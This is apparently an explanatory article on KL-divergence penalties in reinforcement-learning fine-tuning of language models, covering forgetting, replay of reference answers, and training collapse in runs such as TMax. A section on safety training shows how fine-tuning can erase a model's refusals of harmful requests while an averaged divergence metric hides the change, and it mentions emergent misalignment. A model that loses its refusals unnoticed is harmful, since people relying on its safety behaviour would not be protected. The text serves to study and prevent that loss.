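
The KL direction usually used in RLHF was unreliable. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it led to 4.4 times as much loss in mathematics as no penalty. That ratio may exaggerate the harm, because even a small difference would look large if the unpenalised run lost only a little. The chat score was also poor, so the run may have gone wrong. Still, a developer can't assume that adding the standard penalty will preserve old skills.

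Penalties in the opposite direction worked much better, as *RL's Razor* would suggest. They average over the reference's responses, so they discourage the model from losing any of those responses. CoKL had the best overall balance at every model size, but its lead over replaying the reference's correct answers was small. When the team removed the replayed answers from CoKL, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4, so most of the benefit comes from continuing to train on those answers.

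The team's theory doesn't explain the poor result for the RLHF direction. They prove that an ordinary KL penalty always keeps the optimal policy below perfect accuracy, but the shortfall can be tiny, as in the 99.98% example. They also prove that the optimum preserves the reference's proportions among correct answers, as CoKL does. The large differences in the table must come from training that stops short of the optimum, or from using the same weights for both tasks.

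InstructGPT, for which mixing in pretraining text restored lost skills better than a larger β did, is an older example of the same lesson. Lambert gives the term that Ouyang and colleagues added to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where γ is the weight on pretraining text. Maximising the log-probability of a dataset is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the policy. The pretraining mix is thus itself a kind of KL penalty, but it runs in the opposite direction and covers general text instead of customers' prompts. That probably explains why it worked better. A penalty on the training prompts restrains the policy directly only on those prompts, however large β is.

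DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in a single stage, because training on them one after another often makes a model forget what it learned earlier.

### Refusals and other safety training

Later training can also erase a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A KL penalty on mathematics prompts doesn't directly protect this behaviour, because the penalty doesn't measure changes on prompts outside the training set.

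Including a few harmful requests in the training set helps only a little with monitoring. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts, and the reference refuses 99% of them while the trained policy refuses 10%. The divergence on those prompts is 3.8 nats, but it adds only 0.04 nats to the overall average. A developer who looks only at the average would probably not notice that the policy had stopped refusing most harmful requests.

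A more direct approach would be to apply a separate KL penalty to a set of harmful requests, which need no labels or example answers. Developers could then train on the new task with a small β or none. The main drawback would be that the same weights handle both sets of prompts, so resisting changes on one can also slow learning on the other. The penalty would also preserve the reference policy's mistakes, including refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

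The CoKL results suggest comparing this penalty with replaying the reference's good refusals. They don't show which would work better, because the experiments measured mathematics and chat quality, not refusals. A fair test would measure refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and the score on the new task at several values of β. The penalty and the evaluation would both need a broad range of ordinary prompts to test for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones.

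### Keeping training stable

Some runs collapse without the penalty even when nothing suggests that the reward is at fault. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that removing the KL term easily led to collapse, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that this might be specific to the kind of problem it studied.

A coefficient this small can hardly limit what an ideal optimiser would do, but it could still matter during training. If the team used k3 in the loss, as GRPO code usually does, the pull on a token grows with the ratio of its reference probability to its current one. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00001, the ratio is 50,000, so a β of 0.0001 still gives a pull of 5. A tiny β could therefore stop ordinary tokens from disappearing while leaving the policy almost free to change in other ways.

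Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs also became unstable without a penalty. In such systems, the main danger is often the gap between the policy in training and the older copy that generated the responses. Lambert argues that this gap, rather than the distance from the starting model, is now the main cause of failure in training agents. He reports that the instabilities in TMax grew on tasks that took more than ten turns and did not appear on tasks that took fewer than five.

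In TMax, Ivison and colleagues used divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which ignores a token in the update if its probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two copies of the model. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, it has tripled, which is far outside PPO's usual range, but DPPO still uses the token because the difference is only 0.002. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the change is within PPO's range, but DPPO ignores the token because the difference is 0.15.

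The TMax team also tried a small reference penalty. According to Lambert, a co-author, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. Other changes did more to stabilize training. The team computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, which brought the two copies' probabilities closer together, and sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8. They also made the software that runs the terminal tasks more reliable, and found that this alone could let a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps train smoothly to 1,000. When a run collapses without a KL penalty, developers therefore have reason to look for a fault in the system before settling on a value of β.
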